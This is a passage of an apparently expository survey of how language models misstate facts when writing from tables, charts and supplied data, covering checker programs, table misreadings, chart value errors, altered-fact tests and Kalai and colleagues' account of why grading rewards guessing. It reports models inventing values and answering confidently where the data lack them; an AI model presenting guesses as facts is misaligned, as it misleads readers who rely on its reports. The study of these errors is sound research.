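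Llama 3.1 8B referred only to columns, categories and values in the tables, but the checkers found just 48.7% of its statements true. A test for invented names or numbers would have missed all the false ones. The larger models did much better.

For each model, Eida and colleagues also judged by hand the 600 statements about 30 tables. The last two columns below are calculated from their published percentages and match their totals for all four models.

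| Model | True, by checker (all tables) | True, by hand (sample) | True statements marked false | False statements marked true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 56.3% | 90 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3% | 75.3% | 46 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87.3% | 92.3% | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.8% | 96.5% | 14 | 1 |

The two GPT-OSS models are reasoning models and the two Llama models are not. GPT-OSS 20B beat Llama 3.1 70B despite having fewer parameters, which fits the idea that reasoning before answering helps. But the two families also differ in age and training, and Eida and colleagues don't claim to have separated these causes. GPT-OSS 20B also wrote a narrower range of statements, with more claims about "all". The models weren't compared on quite the same tables, because some runs failed. GPT-OSS 20B finished only 78 of the 100, partly because it sometimes ran out of tokens while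 still reasoning.

The checking programs also had errors, most of them in programs written by Llama 3.1 8B. One program checked the statement that most employees had a performance rating of 4.0 or higher. It marked the statement false because one employee had a rating of 3.8, so it had tested "all" instead of "most". Another checked the statement that at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertiliser. It found a corn farm that used 611 kg, which proves the statement, but reported that farm as a violation.

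In a third case, every player in a table was a guard, a centre or a forward, as the statement claimed, but the checker counted all 15 players as violations. In at least eight cases, the explanation listed no violations but the verdict was still "false". Python ran each program as written. The error was in the translation from English to code, which also relies on a language model.

Eida and colleagues treat the checkers' accuracy figures as lower bounds because 172 of the 211 disagreements were true statements that the checkers had marked false. For the best model, GPT-OSS 120B, the checkers agreed with the human verdict on 97.5% of its 600 statements, but 14 of the 34 statements they rejected (about 40%) were true.

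The checkers are more useful as a filter. Keeping only the statements that passed would have raised the share of true ones from 56% to 89% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.5% to 99.8% for GPT-OSS 120B. These gains apply to small, tidy tables with clear headings. A model that misreads a column may make the same mistake in both the statement and its checker, which would then confirm the error.

A statement can also be true because it claims very little. In the published list of 20 statements about the invented patients, 18 are true, but eight of these make a general claim about only one or two people, despite instructions to the model to avoid such narrow conditions. For example, "All patients with diastolic blood pressure of 91 are non-smokers" is true, but the table contains only one patient with that reading.

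## Misread tables and charts

To decide whether most patients over 60 have high cholesterol, a model has to find the patients over 60 and read the right column for each of them. It can fail at this step even if it knows exactly what "most" means. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, measured how often language models misread a table while working on a task. They call such failures data referencing errors and divide them into two types:

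- **Wrong citation** means that the model cites a value or heading that doesn't match the table. It may give the wrong number, confuse two rows or columns, or invent an entry.
- **Omission** means that the model leaves out something the task requires, such as one row when it has to list all teams with more than five wins.

Yang and colleagues give an example of a wrong citation in which a model named "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)" as an award. The phrase was in the "Organization" column, and the entry under "Award" was "Best Supporting Actress". In their example of an omission, a model listed a table row by row and skipped only the row for 23 October. Both models had parsed the table layout correctly, and Yang and colleagues compare the errors to human oversights.

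### A judge that knows the answer

Yang and colleagues looked for these errors in the whole response, including the steps a model writes before its answer. They used Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to check whether each cited value was in the table and belonged to the right row and column, and whether lists were complete. They told it to ignore mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic. Reasoning models write long responses and often begin a second thought with "Wait", so the researchers split these responses at that word and had Claude check one segment at a time.

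The judge also received the correct answer, because without it the response could mislead the judge. One table gave the Soviet Union 7 gold, 3 silver and 6 bronze medals, with asterisks around the 7. Asked which country had the most silver medals, a model listed 7 for the Soviet Union and named it the winner. Without the correct answer, the judge, Sonnet 3.7, confirmed the silver counts of all ten countries, including the 7. With the answer, it identified the 7 as the gold count and Sweden as the country with the most silver medals, with four.

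Three PhD-level annotators reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and on average considered 92.67% of them correct. The paper doesn't report how many of the judge's mistakes were false alarms rather than missed errors, which matters most for models with low error rates. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of error-free responses, those false alarms would account for about half of the lowest error rate in the study, 5.7%. Knowing the correct answer helps the judge mainly when the model's answer is wrong, so the judge may have missed more of the misreadings in responses with correct answers.

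### How often models misread tables

The main test was WikiTableQuestions, or WTQ, with 4,344 questions about Wikipedia tables.

| Model | Correct answers | Responses with a misreading | Wrong answers with a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.4% | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 14.0% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 16.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.1% | 19.3% | 52.4% |
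| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.8% | 35.5% | 56.4% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 59.8% | 38.0% | 60.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 46.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.7% | 46.5% | 72.8% |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models misread tables less often. But Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time, did worse than a Qwen3 model a tenth of that size. The test used a 4-bit compressed version of Llama 4 Scout, which may have added some errors.

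Table-R1-Zero-7B is Qwen2.5-7B after further training on table questions. The training raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 76%, but misreadings became slightly more common. Yang and colleagues conclude that citing a table correctly is a separate skill from answering questions about it. Response length may also contribute, since a model that writes out more steps has more chances to misread something, and the count includes any response with at least one misreading.

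The format of the table made little difference. Qwen3-8B misread something in 14.0% of responses with JSON tables, 14.3% with Markdown and 17.5% with comma-separated values.

The type of task mattered more. Qwen3-8B's rate was 11% on TableBench (another set of table questions), 14% on checking claims against tables from scientific papers, 18% on writing descriptions of tables, and 34% on FinQA (a set of questions about company reports).

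The FinQA rate may be too high. FinQA questions come with both text and a table, but the judge's instructions mention only the table, so the judge may have flagged numbers that the model took correctly from the text. The published rates also imply that about 30% of Qwen3-8B's correct FinQA answers contained a misreading, compared with 39% of its wrong answers. On WTQ, the figures were 9% and 33%. Misreadings, as the judge counted them, were therefore less strongly associated with wrong answers on FinQA than on WTQ.

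### Why checking again doesn't help

Yang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to use only the table, not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything, and to make sure every cited value matched exactly. This lowered its misreading rate on WTQ from 14.0% to 12.5% and raised the share of correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points.

The instruction probably had so little effect because the task was already clear without it. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B answered each of the 4,344 WTQ questions eight times. For 1,509 questions, some responses contained a misreading and others didn't. The model could read those tables correctly, but not reliably, and a general request for care doesn't identify the row it is about to skip.

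Reasoning models often check their own work, but they can repeat the same mistake each time. Qwen3-8B was asked to count the first places in a table of 20 track cycling results, where the correct answer is 17. It listed the placings one by one but wrote only 19 rows, omitting one of seven consecutive first places. It checked its count several times, once renumbering the rows from 0 instead of 1, but every list had 19 rows, and it answered 16.

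Yang and colleagues propose that after a first error, a model often relies more on what it has written than on the table. In preliminary experiments, they increased a model's attention to the whole table just before it cited a value, and the model made fewer errors. They did not test this at scale, so the cause remains uncertain.

A misreading doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B still reached the correct answer in 47% of its WTQ responses with a misreading, and in 66% of those for claims from scientific papers, where the answer is only "true" or "false". One claim required comparing two scores, 0.714 and 0.763. The model misquoted the first as 0.704 but still correctly concluded that the second was higher. If only final answers were scored, this response would count as correct, but in a written report the incorrect 0.704 might appear in the text.

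### Using a critic to reject misreadings

If a model misreads a table on one attempt and reads it correctly on the next, a second model, which Yang and colleagues call a critic, can help by choosing between the attempts. They first used Sonnet 3.7 as the critic and gave it the correct answers, to find out how much a very good critic could achieve.

Their first method filters complete responses:

1. The model answers the question eight times.
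2. The critic checks every response for data referencing errors.
3. Only the responses with the fewest errors remain.
4. The final answer is either a random choice from these or the most common answer among them.

The next table gives the share of correct answers on WTQ, counting only questions where some of the eight responses contained a misreading and others did not.

| Model | Random choice from all eight | Random choice after filtering | Most common of all eight | Most common after filtering |
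|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 70.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 61.8% | 62.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.0% | 69.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

Taking the most common answer, a standard technique that needs no critic, worked as well as filtering alone for Qwen3-8B. Combining the two worked best for all three models. Across all WTQ questions, filtering raised the accuracy of a randomly chosen answer by 2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 7 for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Distill-Qwen-7B.

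In the second method, the critic checks each segment as soon as the model finishes writing it. If the critic finds an error, the model rewrites the segment, in up to eight tries, and then continues from the new version. This keeps a faulty list from affecting everything after it, without the need to generate eight full responses. The largest gain was on TableBench, where Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 66.7%.

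These gains are close to an upper limit, because in ordinary use the critic can't be given the correct answer. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a small critic, Critic-4B, that works without it. They started from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and trained it on segments of Qwen3-8B's responses that Sonnet 3.7 had labelled. They first trained it to imitate Sonnet's judgements on 2,000 segments. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,712 more, in which the model wrote its own analysis and received a reward when its verdict matched the label. Without the first stage, it produced malformed output.

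The researchers tested the critic on 3,600 segments, half of them with errors, and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. Critic-4B scored 78.2% and the untrained model 69.5%. The untrained model did hardly better than a critic that flagged every segment, which would score 66.7% (50% precision and 100% recall). The labels in this test also came from Sonnet 3.7, so the score measures agreement with the larger model, even where that model was wrong.

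Critic-4B was still good enough to be useful. These are the results on all WTQ questions when the models rewrote rejected segments:

| Model | Correct, no critic | Correct, Sonnet 3.7 with answers | Correct, Critic-4B | Misreadings, before and after Critic-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 14.0% → 10.1% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% → 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.7% | 61.9% | 58.5% | 46.5% → 36.9% |

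The small critic achieved between 44% and 70% of the larger one's gain in accuracy, so the larger critic probably did not succeed only by knowing the answers. Most misreadings remained, however, and on FinQA neither critic raised accuracy by more than about three percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also tried training a critic on errors they had planted, such as swapping two rows or deleting one. The critic did well on responses similar to its training data but got worse on FinQA and on Llama 4 Scout's responses. Planted errors are easy to make, but they apparently differ from real ones in ways that a critic can learn to rely on.

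The tests included no leading commercial models, and Sonnet 3.7 served only as judge and critic, so the 14% and 46% rates don't apply to the strongest models of 2026. Judging by gpt-oss-20b's result, those models probably misread tables less often, but they still do it sometimes. For example, 2026 systems swapped rows from a forecast table in the investment memos.

### Charts with and without printed numbers

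A table gives every value in digits, but a chart may show a value only as the height of a bar or the position of a point, so the model has to estimate it from the picture.

In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to check 1,187 chart descriptions by six systems. The paper illustrates its error types with a chart showing that voter turnout among white, Hispanic and Asian Americans fell between 1986 and 2014. A description can give a wrong turnout figure (a value error) or name the wrong group as the highest (a label error). It can claim that turnout rose (a trend error) or that it fell "sharply" when the decline was gradual (a magnitude error). It can also mention Vietnamese Americans, a group the chart doesn't show.

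The annotators found at least one factual error in 82% of the descriptions. The best system was GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time. Its results differed greatly between two chart collections, VisText and one from the Pew Research Center. Most of the Pew charts have their values printed on them.

| GPT-4V's errors | VisText | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an error | 83% | 50% |
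| Sentences with an error | 37% | 18% |
| Sentences stating a value that got it wrong | 40% (17 of 42) | 8% (10 of 122) |
| Sentences describing a trend that got it wrong | 21% (11 of 53) | 17% (2 of 12) |

The last two rows come from a sample of 30 descriptions per collection. GPT-4V did better on the Pew charts even though their structure is more complicated. Huang and colleagues suspected it was reading the printed numbers instead of measuring the bars against the axis. To check this, they drew one bar chart twice, with and without printed values, and GPT-4V described the labelled version more accurately.

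He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, tested this idea properly. They drew 50 charts in two versions that differed only in whether the values were printed, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recover the data. They measured the average percentage error:

error = (1/n) ∑ᵢ |vᵢ − v̂ᵢ| / |vᵢ|

Here vᵢ is a true value, v̂ᵢ is the model's reading and n is the number of values. When Gemini filled in a whole table, the error was 1.3% with printed values and 7.2% without them. Asking for one value at a time gave almost the same results, 1.8% and 7.4%, so the length of the task was not the problem.

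In another test, Gemini got the structure of the table right, with the correct rows, columns and headings, for 194 of 200 charts. He and colleagues point out that users can easily notice a missing column but have to measure the chart themselves to notice a wrong value. One professional they interviewed had seen models repeat the same value in several consecutive cells.

They then tested eleven models on 3,600 charts without printed values. They divided each error by the largest value in the chart, because nobody can see the difference between 0.001 and 0.1 on an axis from 0 to 100. The best existing model, GLM-4.5V, was off by 5.9% of the largest value on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 6.7%, GPT-4.1 by 7.5% and GPT-4o by 13.4%. Gemini's error was 3.8% on bar charts, 11.6% on pie charts and 28.0% on radar charts, which plot values along spokes around a centre.

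Even an error of 3.8% of the tallest bar's value can reverse a comparison. Suppose the tallest bar in a chart stands for 50, so the error is 1.9, and two other bars stand for 46 and 49. A model that reads those two as 47.9 and 47.1 will name the wrong one as higher. An error of this size can also make a model report a small rise when a line falls slightly.

Human readers, too, can see only that an unlabelled bar is at about 47%, so a careful description would give a rounded figure. If a model writes "47.3%", the chart doesn't support the decimal, even if it happens to be right.

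### Newer models on unlabelled charts

*Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (Berkane, Wang and Majumder, 2026) tests whether newer models can recover the whole table behind each of 1,000 charts. The charts were made from World Bank data and have no printed values. The models' scores, out of 100, fall when values or labels are wrong and when data points are missing or invented.

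| Chart type | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped bars | 95.2 | 67.9 |
| Stacked bars | 89.4 | 69.7 |
| Lines | 87.7 | 38.5 |
| Filled areas | 79.2 | 29.5 |
| All charts | 87.8 | 51.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, scored 61.0 overall. The models rarely got labels wrong. Wrong values were a much larger problem, and GPT-5.1 also added data points that weren't in the chart. Bars are easier to read because each has a clear end, and the bar charts in this test had fewer data points. On a line or area chart, the model has to follow a curve and work out its height above each year. These scores are for tables, so they don't measure how often the same models would write false sentences.

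Berkane and colleagues reduced the errors by having a model read the same chart up to 20 times. A program lined up the resulting tables and took the median reading for each cell. This raised the score of ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash from 35.1 to 43.2 and that of Qwen3-VL from 52.9 to 56.2. As with the tables, repetition helps when errors vary from one attempt to the next. If a model misreads the axis the same way every time, the median will be wrong too.

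*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of where the values get lost. The study tested three open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write an answer. The charts were simple, with up to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number positions. All three models counted a single shape correctly every time but never counted 16 correctly.

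Tartaglini and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a shape's position from the numbers inside the vision encoder. These predictions could be correct even when the model's answer was wrong. The encoder therefore had the information, and the researchers conclude that it is lost when it passes to the language model. Supplying the correct coordinates as text supports this, because the models then did much better on questions about one or a few points. But the coordinates generally made the models worse at judging correlations and clusters among many points. Larger commercial models may have different weaknesses.

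### False claims in chart descriptions

In *ChartFI*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) removed simple charts from a set taken from scientific papers, then asked seven models to describe the remaining 896 in at least 150 words each. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the claims in each description against the chart.

| Model | Claims judged correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.1% |
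| Qwen3.5-plus | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73.5% |

The 16 descriptions that the researchers checked by hand contained 938 points to verify, or about 59 each, so a score of 95% would still mean about three false claims per description. The judge found 88% of the errors in this sample, so the real error rates may be somewhat higher.

The models often mixed up which colour stood for which category and misread the heights of bars and the positions of lines, especially where no values were printed. These mistakes led to false claims about trends, comparisons and extremes. *ChartCap* (2025) reports similar problems on a smaller scale. Of 100 descriptions by several models, 20% gave wrong maximum or minimum values, 13% had errors about the axes and 7% left out data series.

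*Losing the Plot* (2025) tested models on charts with noise or covered parts and found that poor image quality makes these misreadings worse. In its published example, a person can hardly read the damaged chart, but the model still tries to answer.

Language models can describe a chart wrongly even when they work from its data instead of an image. *ChartInsighter* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, the data tables and drawing instructions for 20 line charts. The models wrote 80 summaries with 1,083 sentences, and the researchers found 199 errors in them. Only about 6 were wrong numerical values, partly because the summaries contained few calculations. About 44 gave the wrong direction for a trend, and about 25 named the wrong peak or low point. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that Google's share price rose throughout 2008 and peaked that year, but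 it had peaked in late 2007 and then fallen.

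## When the model's expectations replace the data

GPT-4 had Google's share prices in its input, and its training data probably also included text about them. The two sources usually agree, but when they don't, a model may write what it learned in training instead of what is in the input. A related problem arises when the input lacks something that the kind of text the model is writing usually mentions. The model then has to leave it out or make it up.

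### Altered facts about Czech and Slovak subjects

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested the first situation. They started from questions and answers about local Czech and Slovak subjects, which a language model rewrote as sets of one to nine simple facts. Each set came in up to three versions:

- **True** sets contain the original facts (1,023 sets).
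- **Altered** sets contain real names, places, dates and numbers, but software has swapped some of them at random for others of the same type (912 sets). In one of them, the Battle of White Mountain takes place in 2013 instead of 1620.
- **Invented** sets contain names that language models made up (912 sets).

Nine open models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, turned every set into a sentence or two in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany with about 25,000 speakers. Their instructions were to use only the given facts and keep all numbers and dates unchanged. Most ran with reasoning switched off.

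A model judge, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored the faithfulness of each text from 1 to 5 and listed the wrong claims. These are the average scores for sets that exist in all three versions:

| Models | True | Invented | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

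Altering the facts lowered the average score by only 0.049 points. A drop from 5 to 1 in about one text in 80 would have the same effect. Average scores varied far more between models, from 3.49 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 4.96 for gpt-oss-120b.

The judge may have caused this small difference. The researchers also scored 648 texts by hand, and Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true facts but only 0.16 points for altered ones. That gap is about four times the measured effect, though it may be smaller in the full set because the hand-scored sample contained many difficult cases. With another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the measured effect of altering the facts was 0.177 points, but DeepSeek's scores agreed much less well with the human scores. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they could easily have concluded that models resist facts that conflict with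 their expectations.

The effect might also be small because the models hadn't learned the true facts. A model that has never learned when a Slovak national park opened has no basis for rejecting a wrong date. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to sort the sets into true, altered and invented, the best model got 54% right and the small ones did little better than chance.

They therefore also grouped the texts by whether each model judged the facts to be true or altered. The large models scored 4.94 on sets they judged true and 4.92 on sets they judged altered. The medium models did slightly better on sets they judged altered. The small models as a group did worse on those sets (3.44 against 3.88), but two of the three did better. At least for the larger models, then, whether a model judges the facts to be true seems to make almost no difference to short texts like these.

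Models do sometimes replace the data, however. Llama 4 Scout gave the historical date of the Battle of White Mountain, 1620, instead of the altered one in the data. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not been born yet. Tiny Aya, one of the small models, ignored the altered fact that Austria's short name is "PIENAP" and wrote that Austria is a country in the heart of Europe. Telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative, even if it seemed false, didn't help on average and lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by 0.19 points.

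The battle is one of the best-known events in Czech history. The study may understate the problem for such famous facts because it deliberately used local knowledge, much of it obscure. The task was also easy, because a model can put a fact into a sentence without using any other knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested questions that require a model to combine an altered fact with other facts it learned in training, and the models often fell back on their training.

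### Changing the players' names

*Moneyball with LLMs* (Upadhyay, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of expectation, one that comes with a familiar name. The models read the commentary on a whole game and filled in a table of each player's statistics. This is the reverse of writing a report, but like writing one from a play-by-play log, it requires the model to match hundreds of events to the right players.

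The data covered 998 basketball games from the 2025 season and 498 innings of international cricket. Cricket commentary usually includes a batsman's score when he is out, so the researchers removed those summaries to stop the models from copying them. They then made two versions of the commentary that changed the players' names but not the correct numbers. One used plausible invented names, such as "Lionel Cristiano", and the other used labels such as "player1".

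The table gives the percentage of cells that each model filled in exactly right.

| Model | Basketball, real names | Invented names | Labels | Cricket batsmen, real names | Invented names | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 41 | 35 | 52 | 58 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 29 | 29 | 53 | 43 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31 | 21 | 22 | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 27 | 22 | 39 | 38 | 34 |

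Replacing the players' names with labels such as "player1" and "player11" cut Gemini's basketball accuracy by 27 percentage points. Invented names alone cut it by 21 points, so Gemini apparently relied on knowing the players. The labels are also easy to confuse, but that can't be the main reason for the drop.

What that knowledge contributed is less clear. Most of the models probably weren't recalling the games themselves, since three of the four had knowledge cutoffs in September 2024 or earlier. But a model may know a player's team and his usual figures. Basketball commentary doesn't contain everything needed to work out the official statistics, so a model with that knowledge could fill some gaps with good guesses. If so, part of the 62% came from expectations that happened to be right. Guessing this way could also produce errors in a report, and it may be why two models credited LeBron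 James with baskets that a less famous teammate had scored.

In cricket, Gemini did no worse without the real names, and invented names raised its accuracy on batsmen by about six points. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute this to the more regular structure of cricket commentary. A line such as "Muzarabani to Tamim" names the bowler first and the batsman second, whoever the players are. But when the researchers rewrote the lines to break this pattern and kept the real names, Gemini's accuracy on batsmen fell by only one point. Either the pattern or the familiar names may be enough for Gemini, but the researchers didn't test this by removing both at once. The size of the table could also matter, since a basketball game has about 24 players to tell apart and a cricket innings has at most 11 batsmen.

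GPT-4.1 depended on names in both sports, and its score on cricket batsmen fell 12 points when labels replaced the names. It also scored about 12 points lower on innings from 2025 than on earlier ones. It may have memorized parts of the older matches, although the newer innings could have been harder.

These results seem to conflict with the Czech and Slovak study, where unfamiliar names made almost no difference. Input length probably explains much of this. A model can easily keep nine facts apart using the input alone, but with hundreds of events it may also need prior knowledge of the players.

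### Asking for a value that isn't there

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested the second situation, in which the data lack something. They wrote 750 short documents about finance, law, medicine, news and technology, blanked out one value in each, and asked 14 models for that value. The models ran without reasoning. Any value they gave was wrong by design, so they should have declined to answer. The models did almost perfectly when the researchers put the missing values back, which shows that the models could read the documents.

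The study reports a combined score instead of an error rate. For these questions it works out as

score = 0.75 × r + 0.25 × c

where r is the share of responses that declined or expressed doubt, and c is one minus the model's average stated confidence in its wrong answers. The average score was 0.679. Since c must lie between 0 and 1, r must lie between about 57% and 90%. The models therefore stated a missing value without any qualification in somewhere between 10% and 43% of cases. The lowest score, 0.379, implies that one model did so at least about half the time. A program sorted the responses, and a check against human coders showed that it exaggerated the differences between models, so the figure for the worst model may be too high.

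### Kalai and colleagues' inequality

The older basketball systems, which had no schedule but announced the next game anyway, had the same problem. The theory by Kalai and colleagues covers facts like these, which a model can't work out from any pattern. The full form of their result, for a model that writes statements without a prompt, is

err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V| / |E| − δ

- **V** is the set of valid statements and **E** the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
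- **err** is the probability that the model writes a statement from E.
- **errᵢᵢᵥ** is the error rate on a test called "Is It Valid?". Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training text, and half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities decide the answer: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- **δ** measures calibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements with a probability above 1/|E| and how often those statements occur in the training text.

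The inequality follows from the two ways of failing the test, accepting a false statement and rejecting a valid one.

1. Every false statement that passes has a probability above 1/|E|. The share of false statements that pass is therefore no larger than the probability that the model writes one of them.
2. Every valid statement that fails has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model writes statements with such low probabilities about as often as they occur in the training text, give or take δ. Valid statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of these, so the rest must be false.
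3. Each kind of failure concerns half of the test, so the two rates add up to 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ. Together they can't exceed err + |V|/|E| + δ.

Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) misclassifies 10% of the birthday statements in the validity test, at least 19.7% of the birthday statements it writes will be false.

The first stage of training tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling all its probabilities above 1/|E| up or down together. Later training can change this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The inequality therefore doesn't mean that a finished model must make false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never states a falsehood if it answers a fixed list of questions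 from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know".

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training because most tests reward it. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

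They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence, c, is greater than the threshold, t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure then gains an average of 0.2 points by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3). A model that is 60% sure loses an average of 0.6 points (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it should decline.

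OpenAI's summary of Kalai and colleagues' work gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below show the proposed rule applied to those results.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Score without a penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | −4 | −51 |
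| Score with t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | −56 | −201 |

Without a penalty, o4-mini ranks slightly higher despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points would reverse the order. With t = 0.5, a model that always declined to answer would score higher than both. But neither model's instructions included a penalty, which is why the proposal puts the threshold there.

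OpenAI concedes in its summary that tests don't directly cause false statements. Its argument is that tests influence which models developers choose to build, and nobody has changed the main tests to see what happens. There is some evidence that rewards used in training affect guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some reward for "I don't know" and found that a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without greatly harming performance, particularly in larger models.

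A report differs from a test question because its writer can leave a subject out. The theory also treats a response with one false claim the same as a response with twenty, a simplification that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The incentive could still be similar. If a grader checks whether a match report mentions the next game but not whether the game is real, inventing a game gets a better grade than not mentioning one.

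Grading can't fully explain invented details, though, because the basketball systems of 2017 to 2020 invented fixtures without being trained to do well on question-and-answer tests. The first half of the theory fits those cases better.

### When the answer is in the data

The theory explains much less when the model has been given the correct answer. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work, Kalai and Vempala (2024) see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has received, since one could check each generated text against the document and discard those with mistakes. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn.

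The 2025 inequality is broader because it applies whatever the cause of the errors, but it gives only a minimum error rate. If a model can reliably distinguish a statement that fits the medal table ("Canada won 3 gold medals") from one that doesn't ("Canada won 2 gold medals"), its errᵢᵢᵥ is near zero. The minimum is then also near zero, and any copying errors the model makes need another explanation.

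Kalai and colleagues reply that some errors come from a model that is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. One likely cause is that these models receive the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of as letters. This is a good explanation, but it comes from how the model represents words and was found without using the inequality. It is also hard to apply to Qwen3-8B, which often read the same table correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

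Another explanation, proposed in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), is that a strong association from training can override what the prompt requires, even if the model knows all the relevant facts. For example, when a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

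They tested this on 500 everyday questions of the same type. Gemini got 18 wrong, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. In a second test, the models had to choose between two similar scientists when a detail in the description ruled out one of them. They chose wrongly in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. For many of these errors, the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so missing knowledge can't explain them.

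Hu and colleagues also derive a formula in which the model chooses the more frequent association, but it assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't affect the choice between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result. This assumption also can't hold for data-to-text generation in general, because the large models in the Czech and Slovak study nearly always reported altered facts as given. Those models only had to put the facts into a sentence, whereas the car wash question requires the model to work out something that nobody has stated.

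## How a language model does arithmetic internally

Reports often need numbers that aren't in the data, such as a half-time score or a growth rate. A language model that writes such a number without showing steps or running a program has to calculate it internally before producing the next token.

A model passes its input through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a set of neurons then transforms the information at that position. None of these parts is built to do arithmetic, so any ability the model has to add comes from training.

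### How digits become tokens

How well a model adds numbers depends partly on how software splits them into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their software split longer numbers into groups of three from the left. People group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested whether the direction matters by inserting commas, which force the software to group from the right. They gave the March 2023 versions of both models eight worked examples, then asked them to add two numbers of seven to nine digits.

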